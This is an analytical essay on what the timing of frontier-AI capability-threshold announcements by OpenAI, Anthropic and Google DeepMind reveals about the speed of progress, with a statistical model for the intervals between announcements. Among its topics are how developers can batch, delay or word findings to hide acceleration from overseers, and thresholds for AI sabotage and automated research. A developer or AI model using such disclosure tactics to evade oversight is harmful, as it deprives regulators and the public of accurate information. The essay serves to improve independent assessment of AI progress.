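# What the timing of AI capability-threshold announcements reveals about the speed of progress

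## What a threshold announcement says and what its date adds

Companies that build advanced AI systems publish capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, described in advance, that trigger stronger safeguards. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, a model counts as High in biology and chemistry if it gives people with only basic training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. It counts as Critical if, for instance, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it deploys a High model, and also during development for a Critical model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains a similar table, with rows for weapons, sabotage by AI systems in sensitive positions, and the automation of research.

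A threshold announcement is a public statement that a developer's systems have, or have not, reached a level of this kind. OpenAI made one on August 7, 2026 about Astra, a model it had not yet released. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical ability in cybersecurity. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the company's threshold for automated AI research, but conceded that crossing it was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Throughout, a "developer" is the party that announces, an "observer" is anyone who reads the announcements, and a "rival" is an observer who competes with the developer.

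OpenAI said it made the Astra announcement because the public and security specialists ought to know about a possible shift in capabilities. The same post listed the internal work that the company was pausing as a result. Developers also face legal pressure. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework explaining how its practices align with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Some commitments are voluntary, such as Anthropic's promise to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose risks of sabotage or automated research well beyond those the company has already analyzed in public.

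A single announcement gives only a rough indication of a model's capability. OpenAI sets two thresholds in each category, so a model can fall into only three bands: below High, High, or Critical. A model that barely reaches High gets the same label as one just short of Critical, although the second may be far more capable. More generally, if a developer has announced crossing threshold K but not the next threshold, K′, an observer knows that capability C is at least K. The observer can conclude that C is below K′ only by assuming that the developer announces crossings promptly. The Astra announcement was even less precise, because "cannot rule out" means the model could be on either side of the Critical threshold.

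### The running example

Suppose four thresholds lie 10 units apart on some capability scale, and a developer crosses them at months 0, 10, 16 and 20, announcing each crossing the same day.

| Threshold | Crossing date | Interval since the previous crossing |
|---|---|---|
| First | Month 0 | – |
| Second | Month 10 | 10 months |
| Third | Month 16 | 6 months |
| Fourth | Month 20 | 4 months |

An observer learns from any one of these announcements only that the developer is at or above a certain threshold. With all four and their dates, the observer can trace the developer's progress and see that it sped up. The first 10 units took ten months, the next 10 took six, and the last 10 took four. Even if the developer had worded every statement as tersely as possible, the observer could still trace this progress, because anyone can note the day a statement appears.

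An interval is the time between two successive crossings or between two successive announcements. In the example the two intervals are equal, but in practice they can differ a lot, so it matters which one a person means. The crossing date is the day the capability reached the threshold. Often even the developer does not know it, since tests happen only now and then and their results need interpretation. The announcement date is the day the public learns of the crossing. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, found a possible gap between the two dates when it reviewed Anthropic's account of the risks from automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early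 warning threshold. Some disputes of this sort could be settled by a timestamp, which is verifiable evidence of when a crossing happened rather than when the developer announced it. A test log that an outside auditor saw at the time would be one example.

A developer can also separate the two dates on purpose by batching, which means holding several crossings and announcing them together. If the developer in the example had kept quiet after month 0 and announced the other three crossings at month 20, the observer would know the total distance and time but would not see the steepening. With fixed reporting dates, reports appear on days that a developer or regulator set in advance, whether or not the developer has crossed a threshold. Anthropic's rule of publishing a Risk Report every three to six months comes close to this, though a three-month window leaves the company much choice about the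 day.

Real thresholds are less tidy than the ones in the example. OpenAI defines High and Critical in words, with no stated distance between them, and its categories don't share a scale. It described its models as approaching the High threshold for biology in June 2025 and announced possible Critical ability in cybersecurity fourteen months later, but those fourteen months don't measure progress on any single scale. Crossing a threshold can also change how long the next one takes to reach, because thresholds are meant to make the developer change what it does. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published eleven days after the Astra announcement, OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in one stage of training for its latest models and said that its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold. It attributed the slowdown to the Astra finding, a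 separate security incident and rapid progress in its research.

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, made a proposal that would bring practice closer to the example. He argued that developers should track perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (lower is better), and agree on successive "common limits" based on it and on other measurements. Each developer would stop at a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached an agreed milestone. Announcements of reaching these limits would mark points a known distance apart on a numerical scale. However, Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, pointed out that Anthropic's models split text into more pieces per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per piece and makes a naive comparison between the companies misleading. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring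 model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, noted that perplexity does not depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve science problems, among other things. A developer that honored the limits would also wait at each one, so the time between announcements would include waiting as well as progress.

### Level, average speed and acceleration

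An observer of the running example might want to know how capable the developer's systems are now (the present level), how fast they have been improving, or whether the improvement is getting faster. Speed is capability gained per unit of time, on whatever scale is in use, and average speed is the total gain divided by the total time. Acceleration is a rise in speed, most usefully stated as a ratio to the speed in an earlier period. One announcement gives a lower bound on the level. Calculating an average speed requires two dated crossings and the distance between the thresholds, and measuring acceleration requires at least three crossings.

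Two developers can reach the same level at the same average speed while one is speeding up and the other is slowing down. Suppose a second developer crosses the same four thresholds at months 0, 4, 10 and 20, which reverses the order of the first developer's intervals. At month 20, both have just reached the fourth threshold, having covered 30 units in 20 months. But the first developer's intervals have been getting shorter and the second's longer, so an observer should give very different estimates of when each will cover the next 10 units.

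Any figure for acceleration depends on the scale used to measure progress. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index of AI capabilities grew almost twice as fast over the most recent two years as over the two years before, with a 90% acceleration in April 2024. Epoch AI considered this consistent with results on METR's measure of how long a task AI systems can complete, which showed a 40% acceleration in October 2024. Both results show progress speeding up that year, but the first acceleration is about twice as large as the second. So no one can check a claim that a developer is moving "twice as fast" unless it specifies a scale and a baseline period.

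### Thresholds on speed itself

The thresholds in the running example are all levels of capability, but some real thresholds concern the speed of progress. Anthropic will consider its threshold for automated AI research met in either of two cases. The first is a level of capability at which its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is what the company calls "dramatic acceleration". For this, Anthropic must see, or expect to see, aggregate capabilities improve at double both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much to the research. Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling.

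Doubling here means making as much progress in one year as the baseline would bring in two. In Anthropic's example, a baseline year brings 3 times the computing power and a threefold gain in the efficiency of algorithms, for an effective increase of 9-fold. Two such years bring 9 × 9 = 81-fold, so a year at double speed means an 81-fold increase, not an 18-fold one. Readers could have taken an earlier version of the threshold to mean doubling the productivity of researchers. Anthropic reworded it in April 2026 to exclude that reading, since doubling researchers' productivity need not double progress.

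OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement has the same two-part structure. A model crosses it by being a superhuman research scientist, or by causing a generational improvement in one fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. The second condition requires a fivefold speed-up, while Anthropic's requires a twofold speed-up from a different baseline. The two companies could therefore progress at the same pace, and one could truthfully announce that it had crossed its threshold while the other truthfully announced that it had not.

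When a developer announces that it has crossed a line of this kind, observers learn about acceleration from that one statement, without needing a series of dates. (In the running example, with the first interval as the baseline, the developer would pass a doubling line somewhere before month 20.) But the statement is as coarse as any other. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledged in its public report of August 2026 that AI had sped up its research a good deal, but put the gain at less than twofold. In the private version, the company gave a central estimate just under two and admitted that the true figure could plausibly be higher, and METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. Readers of the public version could not have known whether the figure was closer to 1.97 or 1.3.

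Whoever sets a threshold usually also decides who has crossed it. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that self-improvement was the only tracked category with no outside evaluator in OpenAI's published documentation for GPT-5.5. Outsiders with access can judge for themselves. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that by November, METR estimated that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing roughly twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. Ajeya Cotra of METR took this to mean that Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

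### Showing the level and hiding the speed

A developer may be willing to announce that its model is dangerous enough to need strong safeguards, but not want rivals to know how quickly it got there or when to expect the next step. The redactions in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) fit that pattern. Anthropic let METR publish its highest-level conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it "could accelerate other AI developers". Pachocki acknowledged a similar drawback when he published OpenAI's perplexity figures, which give competitors a clearer picture of the company's position, but judged that the need for shared safety measures outweighed it. People outside the companies want to know how fast AI is progressing because it affects how long they have to prepare. Anthropic's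 *When AI builds itself* concedes that public benchmarks reveal a lot about what systems can do but cannot reveal how much AI is speeding up AI development. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* therefore proposes that developers publish how much of their research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic has thus redacted METR's evidence while also asking for more disclosure about pace, and whether either position is right depends on what rivals and regulators would do with the information.

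### Theory from other fields

Information design is the economic theory of choosing what others will learn, and when, to influence what they do. In *Dynamic Information Design*, Farhadi and Teneketzis (2020) studied a case close to a delayed announcement. One party sees when a system jumps from a good state to a bad one and wants a second party to detect the jump as late as possible. They proved that the first party does best by giving no information until a certain time, sending a partly random message at that time, and telling the truth afterwards.

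That result requires commitment, which means the sender is bound to a disclosure rule chosen before the facts are known. Without commitment, the sender picks a message after seeing the facts, which economists call cheap talk, and the receiver has to ask why the sender picked that one. Farhadi and Teneketzis assume a sender who can never revise the rule, but AI developers are only partly bound by theirs. Anthropic published five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and the May version changed the rules on when the company must publish an analysis of an individual model.

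The ratchet effect is the incentive to hide good performance because someone will use it to set harder terms later. The standard example is the Soviet factory manager who held back output in a good year, knowing that planners would raise the next year's quota to match a high result. A developer that expects a regulator to respond to fast progress with tighter rules has a similar reason to look slow.

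Economists and engineers built most of this theory for other settings. Farhadi and Teneketzis list school grading, medical testing, insurance and routing software among the applications of information design. In their own model the jump happens once, whereas an AI developer crosses one threshold after another and the observer cares about the time between crossings. The nearest work on AI uses finer data than threshold announcements. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) plotted the perplexity figures that OpenAI had published for 13 models against their release dates and fitted two straight lines. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. They had a measured value for every model, whereas an observer of threshold announcements has to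 attempt the same inference from a handful of dates.

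## Establishing what each announcement date marks

To measure the speed of progress from a few dates, an observer has to know what happened on each one. A typical threshold announcement involves four events. First, the developer's systems reach the threshold (the crossing). Then someone at the company notices by running a test or studying a graph (the detection). Next, the company decides that the evidence is strong enough for a formal finding. Finally, it publishes the finding. Outsiders usually learn only the publication date.

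The delays between crossing a threshold, detecting the crossing and announcing it vary a lot. OpenAI announced its finding about Astra within a day of reaching it. Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026) on August 14, but the report covered only the period up to July 15, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, so its newest findings were at least 30 days old. The delay between crossing and detection is the hardest to estimate. If a developer tests its models once a quarter, a model can cross a threshold the day after a test and go unnoticed for about three months.

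### Bounding the crossing from both sides

Outsiders can rarely determine exactly when a developer crossed a threshold, but they can often bound the date. The crossing falls between the latest evidence that the developer had not yet crossed and the earliest evidence that it had. Each bound is the day the evidence describes, which may be well before the day it became public. For instance, Anthropic's August report can support a lower bound of July 15, but it provides no evidence about the following 30 days.

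Suppose that the developer in the running example crosses the third threshold at month 16, as before, but tests its models only at months 12, 15 and 18. The first positive result comes at month 18, and the company publishes it at month 19, after checking it and writing it up. An observer who relies on the publication date will place the crossing three months late. An observer who knows the test dates and results will correctly place it between months 15 and 18. If the company also discloses that its staff had been using the model that tested positive since month 16.5, the crossing must have happened by then, and the range narrows from three months to six weeks.

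Dates of internal use are therefore valuable. Brinsa counts the day a model became available to most Anthropic employees among the most useful dates in METR's assessment of the company. Some models have no public launch date, so anyone who tracks only product launches will miss them. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic disclosed in August that it had built a model more capable than Claude Mythos 5 and had no plans to release the new model.

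Statements that a model has not reached a threshold are also useful, because they supply the lower end of the date range. Developers often make them in system cards or model cards, which describe a model's tests and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 contains one positive and one negative finding about chemical and biological weapons. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, noted that Google DeepMind's card for Gemini 4 Argon lists both levels for machine-learning research as not reached.

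| Made public | Developer | Statement | What the observer can bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic | First models with filters against help with biological weapons | Nothing directly: this is the start of a safeguard |
| June 2025 | OpenAI | Models are approaching High in biology | Lower end for High |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 has not crossed the threshold for automated AI research | Lower end, under the wording of the time |
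| August 7, 2026 | OpenAI | Astra may have reached Critical in cybersecurity | Neither end: the model could be on either side |
| August 14, 2026 | Anthropic | AI has sped up the company's research by less than a factor of two | Lower end of July 15 for a doubling |
| September 1, 2026 | Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 can help a person with basic training make a known weapon, but cannot replace the rare experts needed for a new one | Upper end for known weapons, lower end for new ones |
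| By mid-October 2026 | Google DeepMind, cited by FutureSearch | Gemini 4 Argon has reached neither level for machine-learning research | Lower end for both levels |
| November 10, 2026 | Anthropic | The company has met its threshold for a doubling | Unclear, because the finding rests on forecasts |

The rows concern different abilities, so the gaps between their dates don't measure how fast anyone progressed. Some rows also need to be traced to an earlier model. Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 the same biological safeguards as Fable 5, an earlier model, which suggests that its finding about known weapons was not new in September. The upper end should come from the first model to receive that finding, not from the filters of May 2025, because a company can add a safeguard before it is sure that a model needs one.

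FutureSearch estimated a roughly 30% chance that Google DeepMind will report crossing a capability threshold by late 2027. The chance that it will cross one could be higher, because the company could do so without noticing or without reporting it.

### Findings that don't date a crossing

When a developer says it "cannot rule out" that a model has crossed a threshold, the announcement marks the date when its tests could no longer show that the model was below the threshold. That date depends on the quality of the tests as well as the ability of the model. Suppose the threshold is 10 units, capability grows by one unit a month, and the tests are accurate to within 4 units. A cautious developer, who announces as soon as the true value might be 10, will do so when the model is at 6, four months before the crossing. A developer who waits for proof will announce when the model is at 14, four months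 after it. Their announcements would be eight months apart even though their models progressed at the same rate. Worse tests widen this gap. If the margin of error grows to 6 units, perhaps because the models now get nearly every question right, the cautious developer will announce two months earlier still, and an observer could mistake this for faster progress. A precautionary finding is therefore best recorded as the date when the developer could no longer rule out a crossing, not as the date of the crossing itself.

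Risk ratings are also easy to confuse with capability findings. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes Anthropic's argument that the risk of sabotage from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was "very low but not negligible". Such a rating depends on a model's tendencies and the safeguards around it as well as its capabilities, so a developer can cross a capability threshold while the risk stays low. METR thought this might have happened at Anthropic by July 15, 2026. Only a finding about the capability itself can serve as a lower end.

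The publication date is normally the latest possible date for the crossing, since a company can't observe a crossing before it happens. But when a finding is based on a forecast, such as a developer's announcement that it expects its next models to cross a threshold, the crossing may come months after the announcement, or never.

Developers also revise their thresholds, and a change in wording can create or cancel a crossing on a day when no model changed. Anthropic's August report has sections on updated thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons, and on the dates the reports cover. The interval between two findings may mislead if they used different versions of the policy, so an observer should record which version each one used.

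The February 2026 finding about Claude Opus 4.6, for example, concerned automated research, but it is poor evidence about whether the pace of progress had doubled. When METR (2026) reviewed the supporting report in May, it objected that Anthropic's argument did not account for the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. METR also thought that the company's survey of how its staff used the model provided little evidence about risk, because the sample was small and the questions were coarse, and it found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on evidence that had emerged since the model's release. An observer could reasonably use February as a lower bound on the date of full automation, but shouldn't use it as one for acceleration.

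Finally, capability rises in jumps because it depends on discrete models. Suppose a developer's best model is at 8 units, its next one is at 23, and there are thresholds at 10 and 20. The developer crosses both thresholds on the same day, so the interval between crossings is zero, which implies an infinite speed. It makes more sense to divide the 15-unit gain by the time between the two models. If the next model instead reaches 19, it crosses only the first threshold but is already close to the second, so the next crossing may follow almost immediately without any acceleration.

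Unreleased versions can fill in some of these jumps. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), on LessWrong, points out that two internal Anthropic models in a METR graph have the same dates as public ones, and treats each pair as versions of one underlying model. The scores in each pair differ by 1.6 to 1.7 points. At the recent trend of about 29 points a year, that is about three weeks of progress, so plotting one version instead of the other can shift a crossing by about three weeks.

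### Anthropic's threshold for a doubling of its pace

Most of the problems above apply to the statements Anthropic made between August and November 2026 about its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

Anthropic's public report of August 14 put the acceleration below a factor of two. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported the same day that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code merged into the company's products. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the speed-up of 2025, but believed that AI had since been a key factor in keeping progress fast. Brinsa reports that in the private version, the company thought its estimate of just under two was more likely to be too high than too low. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told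 readers more than "less than two". Both phrases fit the 1.97 that METR had calculated, but only "less than two" sounds like a clear negative finding.

Over the next two months the published estimates rose. On September 1, Anthropic described the effect of Mythos 5.1 on its research as in line with current trends. In its late-September card for Claude Opus 5.5, it estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, and a later card for a Haiku model had a figure of about 1.7, according to Mowshowitz. METR's estimate was higher still, at 1.9, which he attributes to the addition of recent internal models. At least part of the rise from 1.5 to 1.9 came from better data about the same months, so plotting the figures by publication date would overstate how much Anthropic accelerated in those six weeks.

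The next statements appeared in documents for investors in Anthropic's planned public share sale. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on October 26, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. In Amendment No. 1, filed a week later, it added that this had already occurred. It also wrote that its estimates and its expectations for future models indicated that it "may imminently meet" the threshold (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

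METR published its assessment three days later, on November 5. On November 9, Anthropic published *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) and a system card for the new models. In the card, Anthropic said it did not consider Mythos 5.2 to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, it filed Amendment No. 2 to its prospectus and stated that it had determined that the threshold was met. Zinner points out that the two statements are compatible. The system card concerned a single model, while the determination was based on the overall rate of progress and on what Anthropic expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The policy allows this because the company need only "observe or expect" a doubling for it to apply.

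### What METR measured

METR's assessment is the main independent evidence about when the doubling happened. Its staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. METR did not request or receive access to try the unreleased models itself. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety. METR also disclosed that one team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's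 work.

The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. METR found that the scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before it, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it accounts only for uncertainty in each model's score, not for the choice of models. METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. The estimate dropped to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that the index may have scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. The first explanation would make the acceleration look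 larger than it was.

METR based its overall estimate of about twice the historical rate on the index and other evidence, and most of the team supported it. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks with answers that people can grade, and METR was unsure how far it applies to other work. The team gave little weight to staff polls on Slack, in which employees reported that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster, on average, at their own work. Such gains may not speed up a whole project as much, because someone who sets up an experiment in an afternoon may still wait weeks for a training run.

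AP (2026) simplified the comparison when it reported on November 5 that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's baseline was the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025. A reader who took the baseline from AP would date the acceleration too late, because the faster period had already begun by November 2025.

METR also estimated how much of the acceleration came from AI. It was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large role in late 2025, but guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. One researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus. If METR is right, AI became the main cause of the acceleration some time after it began, so the start of the faster trend doesn't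 date a doubling due to AI.

The 80% figure also affects whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold at all. Suppose progress runs at twice the old rate and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. Without AI, progress would run at 1.2 times the old rate, so AI speeds it up by a factor of about 1.7. On a strict reading, Anthropic's policy sets the threshold at double the rate expected without significant help from AI, which here would be 2.4 times the old rate. But the policy also requires only that automation plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling, and a reader who stresses that clause could accept twice the old rate as enough. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, seems closer to this second reading. People who agree on every measurement could therefore date the crossing many months apart, depending on which reading they use.

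Even with a settled definition, a change in speed is hard to date, because speed is an average over some period. If a developer's pace doubles overnight, an observer who compares the average pace of the last 12 months with the old pace will find a ratio of only 1.5 after six months, and will not find a ratio of 2 until a full year has passed. A shorter period would reduce the delay but contain fewer models, so each model's score would affect the average more.

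Mowshowitz accepts that, from the public models alone, one could argue for a single jump with Claude Mythos and no lasting change in the rate, but the internal models make that hard to maintain. dprkay found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also fits METR's graph quite well. Allowing ten weeks for the new model to affect research raised this to 1.69. On that basis, dprkay guessed that Anthropic's acceleration was more like 1.5 times for much of 2026 and reached 2 only recently. Under METR's fit, which has a single break in October 2025, the faster rate applied throughout 2026. The error bars are too large to tell from the graph alone which of the two is right.

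### The redactions

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and used it to remove most of METR's key evidence. METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. It published a table of what it had seen but could not discuss, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. METR noted that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

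Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them, arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. METR recorded this rationale without endorsing it, and replied that readers now had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". It also warned that its willingness to criticize redactions could affect its future access to companies.

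McCandlish's concern is reasonable for some of the material. A detailed account of which research methods had worked would help a rival far more than the dates when Anthropic's staff got access to its models. But the redactions prevent outsiders from checking some of the most important claims. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic removed the analysis of the bottlenecks. It also removed the forecasts for future models, the type of evidence it cited five days later when it declared the threshold met. According to Zinner, the company did not specify in the amendment which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when.

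### Why the 118-day bracket is not firm

Anthropic reported that it was below a factor of two as of July 15 and announced on November 10 that it had met the threshold. These dates seem to place the crossing somewhere in the 118 days between them, and an observer might use the midpoint, September 12, as an estimate.

The lower end, July 15, depends on a finding of 1.97, which is only 1.5% below the threshold of 2. The plausible errors in every estimate of this acceleration are at least ten times that size. Neither METR nor Anthropic, in its private report, ruled out an earlier crossing, though Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking the threshold had not been crossed by that date. July 15 is therefore a probable lower end. A safer one would be October 2025, when METR's baseline period ended, but the bracket would then cover more than a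 year.

November 10 is an even weaker marker, because it is a publication date and the finding rests on a forecast. It is a valid latest possible date for when Anthropic came to expect a doubling, and Anthropic probably made the decision in the eight days after it wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. But the date doesn't set a limit on when progress actually doubled. That could have happened before July 15, on METR's more generous readings, or it could still have been ahead on November 10, as one would expect if the future models were essential to the finding.

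An observer should therefore keep two entries. The first is for Anthropic's formal finding, which was decided between November 2 and November 10. The second is for the doubling itself. A cautious lower bound for its date is October 2025, a probable one is July 15, and there is no upper bound until Anthropic or an outside evaluator reports a doubling in observed data. The dates in the first entry are much more precise, but they mainly record what happened to a document, so only the second entry should be used to estimate speed from the intervals between crossings.

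### How the share sale affected the timing

Companies that sell shares in the United States are liable for material errors and omissions in their registration statements, so Anthropic had reason to revise its wording as its view changed. It also had to follow the sale's timetable. Rijo explains that a first amendment usually answers comments from the regulator's staff or updates the accounts, and that this one updated the accounts. Anthropic needed to add its results for the quarter that ended on September 30. The "may imminently meet" wording became public in the same filing on November 2, but the underlying forecasts could have changed that week or several weeks earlier.

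The sale probably also made the November 10 finding public sooner. On Anthropic's usual schedule, the next Risk Report was due between mid-November and mid-February. Zinner found no separate announcement of the finding in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, though the company had promised in the Mythos 5.2 card to publish more soon on trends in acceleration. If Anthropic had not had a prospectus to amend, it might have held the finding for that publication or for the next Risk Report, and observers would have recorded a later date for the same event.

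The legal setting may have influenced the decision as well as the publication. A company describing risks to investors generally has more to fear from omitting a risk than from including one that never materializes. That would favor an early finding based on expectations over a later one based on measurements, although no public evidence shows that this happened here. The regulator's process also encourages revision. Anthropic's October prospectus carried the standard notice that it was incomplete and might change, and the company filed *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on November 17.

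Anthropic's filings of October 26, November 2 and November 10 went from giving a general warning to reporting a crossed threshold in 15 days, mostly because of the schedule of the share sale. Treating them as three measurements of the company's progress would overstate its speed.

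## Estimating speed from the intervals between announcements

We assume for now that the developer announces each crossing on the day it happens. The simplest estimate of speed is then the distance between two consecutive thresholds divided by the time between their announcements. In the running example, this gives 1.0, about 1.67 and 2.5 units a month for the three intervals, and an average of 1.5 over the 20 months.

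The average speed is the total progress divided by the total time. Averaging the three speeds instead gives 1.72, which is wrong because it counts the four fast months as heavily as the ten slow ones.

None of these figures has a margin of error. A developer might reach a threshold early because a training run went unusually well, or late because one failed. An observer needs a model of this random variation to judge how much of a short interval is due to luck.

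### Steady progress with random variation

A standard model is Brownian motion with drift, which treats capability as a steady climb plus a random wander. Over t months the climb adds m × t units, where m is the speed the observer wants to estimate. The wander adds an amount with mean zero and standard deviation s√t. If s is 1 unit per square-root month, the wander is typically about 1 unit after one month, 2 after four months and 3 after nine. The climb grows faster than the wander, so the speed becomes easier to estimate as time passes.

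A Brownian path sometimes falls, unlike the capability of a developer's best model, but this doesn't affect the dates because each one marks the first time the path reaches a threshold. The steady climb also has some empirical support. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) found that the capability of the best AI models rose roughly in a straight line over time, even though its capability scale used no dates.

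In this model, the time needed to cover a distance d follows the inverse Gaussian distribution. Its mean and variance come from a short argument:

- At the moment of crossing, capability has risen by exactly d. It rises by m a month on average, so d equals m times the mean interval, and the mean interval is d/m.
- The difference between d and m × t is the wander. Its variance is s² times the mean interval, or s²d/m. But d doesn't vary, so the variance of the difference is also m² times the variance of the interval. Setting the two equal gives the interval a variance of ds²/m³.

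With d = 10 and s = 1, a developer moving at 1 unit a month takes 10 months on average, with a standard deviation of 3.2 months. A developer moving at 2.5 units a month takes 4 months on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 months.

The observer has to work backward, from intervals to speed. The probability density of an interval t is

f(t) = d / (s√(2πt³)) × exp(−(d − mt)² / (2s²t))

The unknown speed m appears only inside the squared term. The best estimate is the value of m that makes the observed intervals most probable, which means the value that makes the sum of (d − mt)²/t over all the intervals as small as possible. At the minimum, the differences d − mt add up to zero, so

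m = total distance / total time

This estimate is still the total distance divided by the total time, but now it has a margin of error. The standard error is approximately s divided by the square root of the total time. The estimate also has a small upward bias of s² divided by the total distance, or about 0.03 units a month in the running example.

The error in the average depends on how long the observer has been watching, and extra thresholds don't reduce it. If a developer announced 30 crossings, each one unit apart, over the same 20 months, the observer would get the same average and the same error as if it had announced only the last crossing. Watching longer reduces the error, but slowly. At an average of 1.5 units a month and s = 1, the standard error takes about 44 months to fall to 10% of the speed, and a developer may well change speed in that time.

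Richer data would not improve the estimate of average speed either. Suppose an insider sees the developer's test scores every day. If the drift is constant, only the end point of the path and the time taken to reach it help estimate m. The ups and downs along the way help estimate only s. If the public knows the spacing of the thresholds and the developer announces each crossing promptly, the public also knows the end point and the elapsed time on the day of a crossing. Its estimate of the speed is then the same as the insider's, even if the developer keeps every test result secret.

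The insider still has some advantages, because daily scores would show how large s is, whether the speed changed partway through an interval, and how far the developer has come since the last crossing.

### Judging whether the developer sped up

With s = 1 unit per square-root month, the running example gives these estimates.

| Period | Distance | Speed (units a month) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
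| First 10 months | 10 units | 1.0 | 0.32 |
| Next 6 months | 10 units | 1.67 | 0.41 |
| Last 4 months | 10 units | 2.5 | 0.50 |
| All 20 months | 30 units | 1.5 | 0.22 |

If the developer had kept to its first speed, the probability of an interval of six months or less would have been about 7%, which is unremarkable. The probability of an interval of four months or less would have been about 0.2%, which looks like strong evidence that the developer sped up.

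The evidence for acceleration is somewhat weaker than it looks, because the calculation treats the first speed as exactly 1.0 when that is only an estimate. A fairer test measures how badly the three intervals fit any single constant speed. At the best-fitting constant speed, 1.5, the terms (d − mt)²/(s²t) are 2.5, 0.2 and 4.0, for a total of about 6.7. If the speed had been constant, a total at least that large would occur about 4% of the time. Acceleration is still the better explanation, but three intervals are too few to make it certain.

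The result is also very sensitive to s. If s were 2 instead of 1, an interval of four months or less would have a probability of about 10% at the first speed, so it would be only weak evidence of a speedup. The observer can't safely estimate s from the same three intervals, because a constant speed with a lot of luck (an s of 1.5 to 1.8) also explains them fairly well. The estimate has to come from other data, such as the scatter of measured scores around their trend.

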